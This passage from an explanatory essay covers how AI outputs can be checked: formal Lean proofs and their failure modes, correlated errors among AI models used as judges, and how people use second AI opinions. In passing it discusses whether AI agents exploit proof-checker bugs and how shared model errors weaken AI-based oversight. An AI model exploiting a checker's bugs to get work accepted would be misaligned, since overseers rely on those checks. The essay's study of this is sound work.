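Only the first condition depends on people understanding the mathematics, and it concerns a very small part of the code. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap* shows that two of the proof's 175,187 files contain everything it claims to prove. The statement of the hypothesis itself takes up a couple of lines. In ordinary notation, it is

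$$\zeta(s)=0,\quad s\neq 1,\quad s\notin\{-2,-4,-6,\dots\}\;\Longrightarrow\;\operatorname{Re}(s)=\tfrac12$$

The statement is that every zero of the zeta function has real part one half, except the known zeros at the negative even numbers. It was in Mathlib before anyone had a proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described it in a journal 16 months before this proof, so nobody could have worded it to suit the proof.

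Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a log of further checks. According to his *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), all 175,187 files compiled without errors, and the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. A checker called nanoda accepted the whole proof in 28 minutes, and another, con-leche, in just over three. Anyone with a computer that has about 100 gigabytes of memory can repeat the check. Someone who knows no mathematics could confirm that the checkers accept the proof, but would still have to rely on experts for what the statement means.

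### When the statement is wrong

The statement can be harder to confirm. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem holds that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy $a^n+b^n=c^n$ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. One natural-looking way to write this in Lean makes it false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and $0^3+0^3=0^3$. Lean still accepts the false version as a properly written statement.

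Someone would notice that mistake, because nobody can prove a false statement. A statement that is accidentally too weak is more dangerous, because it may be easy to prove and the proof will pass every checker. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and Xena counts 290 results among them that came with Lean code. For about 38 of these, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of a conjecture open since 1960, but its Lean code proves a lesser result, listed in the paper as a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed that it did.

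Some statements depend on many definitions, so a person has far more to read than the two lines that state the Riemann hypothesis. A recent formal proof classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of a large area of algebra. Its statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions written by AI, and the blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully.

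A formal proof may also fail to support the written explanation beside it. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and finds that the Lean proof does not follow the written argument. The theorem can still be correct, because the Lean proof must be valid without the written one. But a student who learns the argument from the written version cannot rely on Lean having checked it. The Riemann proof avoids this problem because it has no written version.

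### When the checker is wrong

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers. Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda both accepted it, but the proof was invalid. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, de Moura (2026) explains that the kernel had failed to check one part of the proof. Nanoda did check that part, but accepted it because of an unrelated bug, which its developers had already fixed in the latest version. Lean's developers fixed the kernel within an hour of receiving a report that isolated the bug.

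People disagreed about what the incident meant for using several checkers. The computer scientist Lawrence Paulson wrote in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that the main kernel let through. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI specialised in cybersecurity had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda had caught all of them. This partly answers Paulson, but these mistakes came from a deliberate search for bugs, and in the one case where a false proof had circulated, the second checker had failed too.

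Lean's developers have since added checkers that come with proofs of their own reliability. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes how Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, and proved that it cannot accept a contradiction, under close supervision by the computer scientist Joachim Breitner. The proof assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent. It rules out programming mistakes in the checker, but not bugs in the software that turns the checker into a running program. To reduce that risk, Breitner used AI to produce a second version in another programming language, since the same bug is unlikely to affect both.

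Claude helped to write both the Riemann proof and con-leche, one of the programs that checked it, and Sutherland ran the checks with Anthropic's coding tool. This would be a serious objection if con-leche were the only checker, but people wrote nanoda and Lean's own kernel, and the kernel also checked the proof that con-leche is reliable. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports never having seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being told to. The Riemann proof could be wrong only if several separately written programs shared a flaw, or had different flaws that the same 17 million lines happened to trigger.

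### Why few fields allow this

Mathematics allows machine-checked proof because a theorem depends only on definitions and axioms, which people can write down exactly. Most questions people bring to AI also depend on facts about the world. For example, whether two medicines are safe together depends on what they do in the body. A computer could check that a conclusion follows from a list of claims about the medicines, but a valid proof can still reach a wrong conclusion if one of the claims is false.

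Translation has a more basic obstacle. Before anyone can state formally that a Chinese sentence tells the patient to stop taking a medicine, they must work out what the sentence means, which is what the doctor wanted to check. Even mathematical prose is hard to formalize. Bastounis and colleagues argue that no program can resolve every ambiguity in it, and that the task is harder than the halting problem, a standard example of a problem no program can solve. Their result concerns all possible texts, so it doesn't rule out converting individual theorems into Lean, which people do successfully. But someone has to judge each time whether the formal version means the same as the original.

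Outside mathematics and software, programs can usually check only part of an output. A lookup tool can confirm that a court case exists. A program like Oksanen's can compare the numbers in an instruction with those in its translation, but if the dose was right, it would miss an error that changed "stop taking this medicine" to "keep taking this medicine".

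## How much agreement between AI models proves

Proof checkers and lookup tools cover few of the questions people bring to AI, but anyone can ask a second AI model. A tenant can run the landlord's Spanish letter through another app, and a patient can ask another chatbot whether two medicines are safe together. If the answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but matching answers are more likely to be right only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes.

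### Juries and echoes

The argument for trusting agreement is older than computers. In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet published a result now known as the jury theorem. Suppose every member of a jury has the same chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, that chance is above 50%, and the members make their mistakes independently. The majority is then right more often than a single member, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the jury grows. If each member is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time:

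$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.784$$

A majority of nine is right about 90% of the time.

The theorem does not apply if the jurors copy each other. In his 2001 paper on novices and experts, Goldman imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Once a novice knows the guru's opinion, the followers' agreement adds no evidence, however many there are.

Goldman's test applies when one expert has already accepted a claim. It compares how likely a second expert is to accept the claim if it is true with how likely they are to accept it if it is false. The second opinion is evidence for the claim only if the first probability is higher. Both are 100% for a follower who accepts whatever a guru says, so the follower's agreement adds no evidence. But the second expert does not have to be fully independent. Suppose 10% of the claims that one model accepts are false, and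 a second model accepts 95% of the true ones and 40% of the false ones. About 4.5% of the claims that both accept are then false, which is less than half the original rate, even though the second model repeats 40% of the first one's mistakes.

When two apps run on the same underlying model, their agreement adds little evidence that an answer is right, much like a follower repeating what a guru said. Models from different companies are partly independent of each other, and researchers have tried to measure how independent they are.

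### Two models and a false claim

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) calls it false agreement when two models accept the same false claim. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the two models' miss rates, meaning the share of false claims each accepts when used as a check.

To find how often both accept a false claim, let $E_1$ equal 1 when the first model accepts it and 0 when it does not, and define $E_2$ in the same way for the second model. The product $E_1E_2$ equals 1 only when both accept the claim, so the rate of false agreement is the average of that product. The average of a product is the product of the averages plus the covariance. The covariance is the correlation $\rho$ times the two standard deviations, and a variable that is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This gives

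$$FA = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the overlap due to correlation between the models' errors. The table applies the formula to 1,000 false claims, of which the first model accepts 10% and the second accepts 5%.

| Error correlation | False claims both accept | First model's 100 errors that the second exposes | Second model's 50 errors that the first exposes |
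|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 5 (0.5%) | 95 | 45 |
| 0.25 | 21 (2.1%) | 79 | 29 |
| 0.69 (the highest possible) | 50 (5%) | 50 | 0 |

Even a correlation of 0.25 makes false agreement four times as common as it would be if the models' errors were independent. That level is realistic, since Gorbett and colleagues measured about the same correlation between the answers of the models they tested. The correlation cannot reach 1 here because the first model makes more errors than the second, so they can share at most the second model's 50 errors.

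The last two columns show that someone who started with the weaker model gains a lot from consulting the stronger one, even if the two models' errors overlap completely, while someone who started with the stronger model may gain nothing from the weaker one.

Requiring both models to accept a claim can also exclude more true claims than relying on one model, because either can reject them. If each model independently rejects 10% of true claims, at least one of them will reject 19%.

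### How many votes a panel is worth

Nine correlated models carry less information than nine independent ones. To express this as a number, statisticians compare the variance of the average vote. According to *SLMJury* (2026), which tested small language models as judges, a panel of $k$ models with error rate $\varepsilon$ and average error correlation $\varphi$ has a variance of

$$\frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{k}\left[1+(k-1)\varphi\right]$$

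A panel of $n$ independent models would have a variance of $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)/n$. Setting the two equal and solving for $n$ gives the effective number of votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

Nine models count as nine votes if they are uncorrelated and as one vote if they are perfectly correlated. For a correlation $\varphi$ between 0 and 1, the effective number of votes stays below $1/\varphi$, however many models are added.

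Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how strongly errors were correlated across nine models from seven families: GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, two versions of Llama 4, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Each model read 1,000 pairs of a short text and a statement, and decided whether the text implied the statement, contradicted it or did neither. The average error correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth only 2.18 independent votes. Five models would have been worth 1.96, and adding more similar models could not raise the total above about 2.6.

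The models' majority answer was right on 72.0% of items. Kohli estimated that models with the same individual error patterns but independent mistakes would have reached about 94%. The best single model reached 71.8%, and on two similar datasets the best model beat the majority vote. Weighting the votes by each model's accuracy barely helped. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more correlated.

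All nine models gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was right 90.9% of the time. If the models' errors had been independent, unanimous answers would almost never have been wrong. Accepting only unanimous answers would still have been much safer than accepting every majority verdict, because only 29 of the 280 wrong majority verdicts were unanimous, a miss rate of about 10%. But it would also have meant rejecting 430 of the 720 right verdicts, a false alarm rate of 60%.

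Kohli counts an answer as right if it matches the label that 100 human annotators chose most often, and a third of the items were among those the annotators disagreed on most. If 45 people choose one label and 40 choose another, a model that picks the second label is marked wrong even though its reading is reasonable. When several models share that reading, the measured correlation between their errors rises. This probably makes unanimous answers look less reliable than they would be on clearer questions.

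Disagreement among the annotators does not fully explain the correlation between the models. On the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine models were still worth only 2.67 independent votes. In a separate test with a fixed answer key, the models chose the better of two answers to a prompt. They were worth 1.99 independent votes, and the panel was 92.7% accurate, compared with 95.5% for the best single model.

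Unanimous verdicts can be reliable even when a panel has few effective votes. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) used seven models, each with three prompts, to check whether product descriptions in Spanish, French, Italian and German supported a stated attribute, such as the colour silver. The resulting 21 judges had an error correlation of 0.36, so they were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, close to the figure for Kohli's panel. An expert reviewed 100 of their unanimous verdicts and found none wrong.

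The task was easier because the answer was usually in the text, and the judges made fewer mistakes that they could share. The reviewed verdicts had also passed a further check, since they matched a label from the program that created the descriptions. Even with an error rate of 2%, 100 correct verdicts in a row could occur fairly easily. Still, the contrast with Kohli shows that the effective number of votes measures how much the judges duplicate one another, not how often they are right.

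### What pairwise correlation leaves out

The effective number of votes depends only on how pairs of models err. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, shows that pairwise errors cannot determine how often all the models in a panel err together. For example, three models might each err on half of all questions, with no correlation between any two. If their errors are fully independent, all three err together on an eighth of questions. But if either all three or exactly one errs on every question, with all four possibilities equally likely, they err together on a quarter of questions, even though each model still errs half the time and each pair is still uncorrelated.

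Some questions may be hard for every model. In a simple version of Chen's argument, every model fails on a share $\pi$ of questions, and on the rest each fails independently with probability $\alpha$. All $m$ models then fail together at a rate of

$$\pi+(1-\pi)\alpha^m$$

If $\pi$ is 5% and $\alpha$ is 10%, a single model is wrong 14.5% of the time. Two models are both wrong 6.0% of the time, and nine are all wrong 5.0% of the time. Adding the second model lowers the rate by more than eight percentage points, while adding the next seven lowers it by less than one.

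Chen found signs of such questions among 67 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%, compared with the 2.1% predicted from their pairwise correlations. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be from about 3% to 8%. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fitted a model to the votes of 28 language models and similarly concluded that when errors are positively correlated, even a very large committee keeps making some mistakes.

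### Why models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and four-option questions, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, pairs matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

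When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same answer if they came from the same company or shared an architecture. Pairs of accurate models also matched more often, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between the models.

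*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion with a different measure. Accurate models often agree because they are both right, so the researchers subtracted the agreement that two independent models of the same accuracy would show. They also counted two different wrong answers as a disagreement. On this measure, more capable models made more similar mistakes.

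Part of this rise could come from errors in the tests. Some benchmark questions have a wrong official answer, and good models will all be marked wrong for giving the same correct one. As models make fewer real mistakes, these questions make up a larger share of their apparent mistakes. But flawed answer keys are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Gorbett and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.28 on a set of simple, carefully checked statements such as "Fifty-one is larger than fifty-two."

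Better models can agree on fewer false claims even when their errors are more correlated, because they make fewer errors. If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.25, they both accept the same 8%. If two better models each accept 5% with a correlation of 0.5, they both accept the same 2.6%. However, checking one model against the other catches a smaller share of its errors in the better pair, 47% compared with 60%.

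Shared habits also lead models to the same mistake. When all nine of Kohli's models were wrong, about half of their wrong answers were "contradiction", although that was the right answer for only a sixth of the items. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) found science questions on which every model gave the same wrong answer, reporting a quantity in the default textbook unit. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, often one that looked plausible at first glance. A vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but someone without legal training would have no way to tell which one.

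Newer models can also agree on an interpretation that people do not share. Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Validity*, asked GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 to diagnose why pupils had made mistakes in 100 excerpts from mathematics tutoring. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, pairs of models scored between 0.76 and 0.78, but the models' agreement with the final human diagnosis was only 0.52 to 0.60. The models tended to diagnose a conceptual gap where people found a different problem or too little information to tell.

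The two human raters' agreement was only 0.59 before they discussed their differences, so the human diagnosis is not a firm standard. All three models also received the same long instructions and 17 worked examples, which may have pushed them towards the same reading. The study still shows that models can agree closely on a task where trained people often disagree. A teacher who saw only the models' answers could easily think the task is clearer than it is.

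### Choosing a model from another company

Kohli's results suggest that picking a second model from a different company helps only slightly. Errors had an average correlation of about 0.44 between models in the same family and 0.39 between models in different families. The most strongly correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies and had a correlation of 0.60.

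Gorbett and colleagues tested the same idea on 15 models with publicly available weights. Most of their comparison relies on probes, simple classifiers trained to predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. With one type of probe, the error correlation fell from 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family to 0.26 for pairs from different families, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another type, false agreement was slightly higher across families (8.9% against 8.4%). These figures come from probes, so they may not match what a user would find by comparing the models' written answers.

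The formula for false agreement shows why the gain is so small. Correlation accounted for only about half of the false agreement, and the models' error rates accounted for the rest. The table compares possible partners for a model that accepts 10% of false claims.

| Second model | Its error rate on false claims | Error correlation | False agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 5% | 0.35 | 2.8% |
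| Different family, equally accurate | 5% | 0.25 | 2.1% |
| Different family, less accurate | 10% | 0.25 | 3.3% |
| Same family, more accurate | 2% | 0.35 | 1.7% |

With these numbers, a more accurate second model is a better check than a more different one. False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% among real pairs, so a user who chooses the second model only by which company made it could end up with a very good check or a very poor one.

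### Finding shared errors without an answer key

Asking one model a question and its opposite can expose a contradiction. Gorbett and colleagues extend this to two models. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", so that exactly one is true. If both models accept both claims, they have both accepted the false one. Counting these cases gives a minimum rate of false agreement, even when the person checking does not know which claims are true.

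In their example, two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10. In six of the 10, both also accept the true claim, so the user can be certain of at least six shared errors. In the other four, both reject the true claim. Those answers are consistent, so the user cannot tell them from correct ones without an answer key.

On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, after correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes. The contradictions alone proved that at least 2% to 11% were false. Half of all claims in these tests were false, so the risk would be lower for a user whose claims are mostly true.

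The method can show that two models are a poor check on each other, but not that they are a good one. A model can be wrong without ever contradicting itself, and such errors add nothing to the minimum. The minimum is therefore likely to fall furthest below the actual rate for the most consistent models.

### When agreement works well

Liu's results are much more favourable. For each problem, Qwen3-235B produced 12 candidate solutions, and Liu compared several ways to select a correct one. One way used a panel drawn from Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. Each panel member solved the problem once, without seeing the candidates or the other members' work, and the most common answer became the panel's choice.

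On 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the panel selected a correct answer 56.7% of the time. That was the highest possible score, because none of the 12 candidate answers to the other problems was correct. Choosing the most common answer gave 36.7%, and having a single model score the candidates gave 30.0%. The panel also matched or beat four models trained specifically to judge solutions.

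Liu calls the rate at which every model on the panel gives the same wrong answer the "shared-error floor", because no check based on agreement can detect those errors.

| Test | Form of the answer | Questions with a unanimous wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | A whole number from 0 to 999 | 0% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | Free-form | 0.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Free-form | 1.4% |
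| OlympiadBench (olympiad mathematics) | Free-form | 4.0% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | Four options | 3.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | Up to ten options | 14.3% |

The two AIME sets have only 60 problems between them, so the true rate there could be a few per cent. The percentages also cover all questions, including those on which the panel disagreed, but a user who trusts unanimous answers needs to know what share of those answers are wrong. That share was only 0.5% on MATH-500, where the panel was unanimous on 85% of problems, but it was 23% on GPQA and 30% on MMLU-Pro.

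On the same measure, Liu's and Kohli's results are closer than their conclusions suggest. Kohli's nine models gave a unanimous wrong answer on 29 of 1,000 items (2.9%), and Liu's rate on GPQA was 3.0%. Liu also acknowledges that a vote does not beat the strongest member when the members differ greatly in ability. They disagree partly because they compared the panel with different alternatives. Kohli compared it with an ideal panel of independent models and with the best real one, which a user seldom knows how to identify. Liu compared it mainly with asking one model repeatedly or having a model grade candidate answers.

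In mathematics, unanimous answers were almost always right. Lower error correlation does not explain this, because Liu's models from different families had an average error correlation of 0.47, higher than in Kohli's panel, though the tasks differed.

### Wrong together and wrong alike

Error correlation measures whether models fail on the same questions, not whether they give the same wrong answer. On a yes-or-no question these are the same, because there is only one wrong answer. On a question with many possible answers, two models can both be wrong and still disagree, so the user can see that at least one of them is wrong. The table shows how often models that are all wrong would give the same answer if each picked a wrong answer at random.

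| Form of the answer | Two wrong models | Four wrong models |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 100% | 100% |
| Four options | 33% | 3.7% |
| Ten options | 11% | 0.1% |
| A whole number from 0 to 999 | 0.1% | About one in a billion |

This could explain the conflict. Gorbett's models judged claims true or false and Kohli's chose among three labels, so their errors often had to coincide. Liu's models had room to scatter on mathematics problems. In Liu's formula, if $s$ is the chance that a wrong model gives the most tempting wrong answer, the floor for $M$ models is

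$$s^M \times P(\text{all } M \text{ are wrong})$$

Suppose four models are all wrong on the same 20% of questions. If the questions are yes-or-no, $s$ is 1 and the floor is 20%. If $s$ is 0.5, the floor is 1.25%.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found that GPT-4.1 often gave no single recurring wrong number on AIME problems. On GPQA's four-option questions, GPT-4.1 and each of three Claude models chose the same wrong option 50% to 71% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 27% to 38% expected by chance. These percentages are based on only 12 to 15 questions per pair. The multiple-choice format may contribute to the overlap, since GPT models in Ding's tests tended to avoid option D whatever it contained.

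Answer format cannot fully explain why models agree on wrong answers. OlympiadBench has free-form answers, yet Liu's panel was unanimously wrong on 4% of its problems, at least as often as on GPQA. Models can all reach the same wrong number by making the same mistake. MMLU-Pro has more answer options than GPQA, which should make wrong answers scatter more, but the panel was unanimously wrong almost five times as often on MMLU-Pro.

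The MMLU-Pro figure may be unreliable. Liu's panel got only about 46% of those questions right, whereas Chen measured Claude Sonnet 4.6, a member of that panel, at 85% on questions from the same test. A gap that large suggests that the two studies prompted the models or graded their answers differently. If Liu marked some right answers as wrong, some of the unanimous "errors" were correct answers.

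Chen tested the effect of format more directly by giving models the same 79 GPQA questions with and without the answer options. With the options, at least one model answered each question correctly. Without them, all the models failed on the same 10 questions (12.7%), probably because they could no longer guess or recognise the right answer. But Chen did not count how often the models gave the same wrong answer in either format. A user comparing their answers would have noticed a disagreement on most of the 10 questions if the wrong answers varied, but would have been misled if the models converged on one tempting answer.

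The age of the models does not explain the conflict either. Studies of recent models have found both reliable agreement and shared failure.

| Study | Models tested | When companies released them |
|---|---|---|
| Kim, Garg and colleagues | More than 350, including Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | Mostly 2024 or earlier |
| Goel and colleagues | Dozens, including Qwen2.5, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 2 | Mostly 2024 |
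| Kohli | Nine, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2024 and 2025 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | 15 with public weights, from GPT-J to Gemma 4 | 2021 to 2026 |
| Liu | Mainly four, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 | 2025 and early 2026 |
| Chen | 67, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Up to mid-2026 |
| Cohn and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 | 2026 |

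Gorbett and colleagues also switched off step-by-step reasoning in the models that had it, so the error rates they reported may be higher than users would see. None of the studies covers the strongest models available at the end of 2026. Those models probably make fewer mistakes, but the 2025 results give no reason to expect their remaining mistakes to be more independent of each other.

### Asking for an answer or a verdict

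A user can consult a second model in two ways. They can paste in the first model's answer and ask whether it is right, or they can ask the original question without showing that answer and then compare the two answers.

If a user asks a second model only whether an answer is correct, a yes that comes from an error both models share looks the same as real confirmation. Models also judge similar models too generously. Goel and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B judge answers from two other models. It marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). Kim, Garg and colleagues found that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because a judge that makes the same mistake marks the wrong answer as right.

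When a user asks the question afresh, wrong answers may differ. This works best when the answer is a number, date or name that anyone can compare. It can also work for computer programs, because a user can compare what they do. In Liu's test on programming exercises, programs passed hidden tests 95.2% of the time when all the models' programs produced the same outputs, and 52.9% when the outputs differed. The office manager with the faulty leap-year program could ask several models to write it and have a computer compare the results for every date up to 2100. If even one program included the century rule, the results would differ, and the manager would learn that something was wrong without knowing the rule.

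Translations are harder to compare when the reader doesn't know the language they are in. The tenant can check whether two English versions of the landlord's letter give the same rent and date. The doctor can't check the Chinese discharge instructions this way, because different wording may not indicate an error and both versions may contain the same mistake. Comparing several models' translations may also add little to a stronger model's assessment, as Metzger found with Buddhist scripture.

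## What people do with a second AI opinion

A second AI model can expose an error only if someone consults it and responds well when its answer differs from the first model's. Surveys and experiments suggest that most people do not consult one, and that those who see two conflicting opinions often cannot tell which to believe.

### How many people ask another AI

*Credible, Not Always Correct* (Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) examined 153 Reddit posts by people who had used AI for their own legal problems. Fifteen of the posts (9.8%) described comparing answers from several models. One user made the models "argue with each other" to find errors and omissions. Only 17.3% of the posts reported any independent check, whether with another model, a legal source or a professional, so more than half of the people who reported checking compared models. The true shares are probably higher,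 since people can check an answer without mentioning it.

In the survey by Warren and colleagues, comparing chatbots was among the least common checks. The Reddit users may have relied on it more because they had few other ways to check an answer. People often take legal problems to AI because they cannot afford a lawyer, and someone without legal training may not know where to look up the law.

Some businesses also check one AI with another. Woollacott (2026), in *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs*, reports research by the firm GWI in which 81% of UK business leaders used AI as an everyday tool. The research also found that 56% of the leaders had based an important decision on AI output that they later discovered was false or misleading. This figure excludes errors they never discovered.

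### When the second opinion is always there

The most careful experiments on second opinions were done before people commonly compared chatbots. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) asked online workers to judge whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. An AI model gave a prediction for each review and was right on 15 of the 20. The task needed no special knowledge and participants could read the reviews themselves, so they could judge the AI's answers more easily than someone with a letter in a language they don't know.

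In the first experiment, with 428 people, a control group saw only the AI's prediction for each review. The others also saw another worker's judgement of each review. The researchers had collected these judgements beforehand from workers who had not seen the AI's predictions. One group saw judgements from workers who often agreed with the AI, a second from workers who agreed about half the time, and a third from workers who seldom agreed.

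All three groups followed the AI less than the control group. They accepted fewer of its wrong predictions, but they also rejected more of its right ones. With the workers who agreed with the AI most often, over-reliance fell by 12 percentage points and under-reliance rose by 6. That sounds like a good trade, but the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so there were three times as many chances to make the new mistake. If *a* is the AI's accuracy, the change in people's accuracy, in percentage points, is

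$$12.0\,(1-a) - 6.1\,a$$

With an AI that is right 75% of the time, this is a loss of 1.6 points, and Lu and colleagues found no significant change in accuracy. Second opinions would neither help nor hurt if the AI were right about 66% of the time. If people reacted the same way to an AI that was right 90% of the time, they would lose more than four points. They might react less strongly to a better AI, but Lu and colleagues also expect second opinions to do more harm as the first AI improves.

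Part of the problem was the quality of the second opinions. The researchers report how often the workers agreed with the AI when it was right and when it was wrong. Because every review had only two possible answers, those figures also show how often the workers were right and how strongly a disagreement suggested that the AI was wrong.

| Workers who gave the second opinion | Workers were right | Workers disagreed with the AI | AI was wrong when they disagreed | AI was wrong when they agreed |
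|---|---|---|---|---|
| Often agreed with the AI | 72% | 23% | 43% | 20% |
| Agreed about half the time | 52% | 50% | 27% | 23% |
| Seldom agreed | 42% | 70% | 26% | 22% |

Without a second opinion, the AI had a 25% chance of being wrong about a review. When the workers who usually agreed with the AI disagreed with it, that chance rose to 43%, so the AI was still more likely to be right than wrong. Disagreement from either of the other groups hardly changed the chance.

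Participants followed the AI less often when a second opinion disagreed with it, whichever workers gave that opinion and whether the AI was right or wrong. According to the researchers' statistical model, a typical participant with no second opinion followed a right prediction 87% of the time and a wrong one 79% of the time. After a disagreement from the workers who usually agreed with the AI, those figures fell to 67% and 55%. People seem to have treated the conflict as a reason to distrust the AI in general. They did not follow the AI more often when the second opinion agreed with it.

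Conflicting advice can also lower the confidence of people who keep their own view. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes an experiment in which 440 people made judgements and received contrary advice labelled as coming from AI. Their confidence fell afterwards, and it fell more among those who rejected the advice.

In their second experiment, with 516 people, Lu and colleagues tested whether the source of the second opinion matters. They used the same workers' judgements but told some participants that they came from another AI model, trained with a different algorithm. The label made no significant difference. All four groups with second opinions rejected correct predictions more often than the control group did, and two of the four were significantly less accurate overall.

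This does not show what a real second AI would do, because only the label changed. A current chatbot would probably judge film reviews far better than workers who were right 42% of the time, so fewer of its disagreements would be false alarms. But it would be more likely than a person to repeat the first AI's mistakes.

### When people have to ask for it

In the third experiment, some of the 336 participants had a button that revealed another worker's judgement. Only 34% to 39% of those participants pressed it. Overall, the groups with the button still rejected more correct predictions than the control group, and the fall in over-reliance was not significant.

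Some of the people who did ask for a second opinion had better results. Lu and colleagues took the 31 people who had asked for at least one opinion from workers who usually agreed with the AI, and matched each with a similar person in the control group. The 31 followed 47% of the AI's wrong predictions, compared with 61% for their matches, and did not reject significantly more right ones. Their accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for their matches, but that difference could be due to chance. People who asked for opinions from workers who seldom agreed with the AI also accepted fewer wrong predictions, but they rejected more right ones.

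Thirty-one pairs is a small sample, and the researchers decided to make this comparison only after seeing that many people had never used the button. People who used it may also differ from those who did not in ways that matching on age, education and similar traits cannot account for.

There is only weak evidence that asking on demand works because people ask at the right moments. Participants who used the button with the frequently agreeing workers pressed it on 51% of the reviews the AI got wrong and 47% of those it got right. The gap was similar with the seldom-agreeing workers, and only marginally significant when both groups were combined. These participants could also read the reviews, whereas someone who cannot read the source text may have no sense of when to ask.

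### Checking a chatbot with another AI

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) tested how people check AI answers under conditions closer to ordinary use. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which country has the most forest per person. Each question appeared beside an answer from a chatbot built on GPT-4.1, and the researchers had arranged for half of the answers to be wrong. Participants could question the chatbot, search the web or open any other tool, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

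About four in ten people opened another AI source, either a different chatbot or one of Google's AI summaries, at least once. That is well above the 9.8% in the Reddit posts, but these participants earned a small bonus for right answers and had a browser open for the purpose. Ordinary web pages were more popular, with 82 people opening some for every question, though 63 never opened any.

Whether people checked an answer depended much more on the person than on the question. Those who trusted chatbots were less likely to open another source and more likely to ask the same chatbot follow-up questions. People were no more likely to open another source when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. Second opinions on demand rely on people sensing when an answer is wrong, and they showed no sign of doing so on obscure facts.

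People who visited more AI sources got more questions right, while visits to ordinary web pages made no difference. Yazan and colleagues conclude that checking with other AI tools can be a good strategy, but their analysis gives reasons to doubt that the checking caused the better results.

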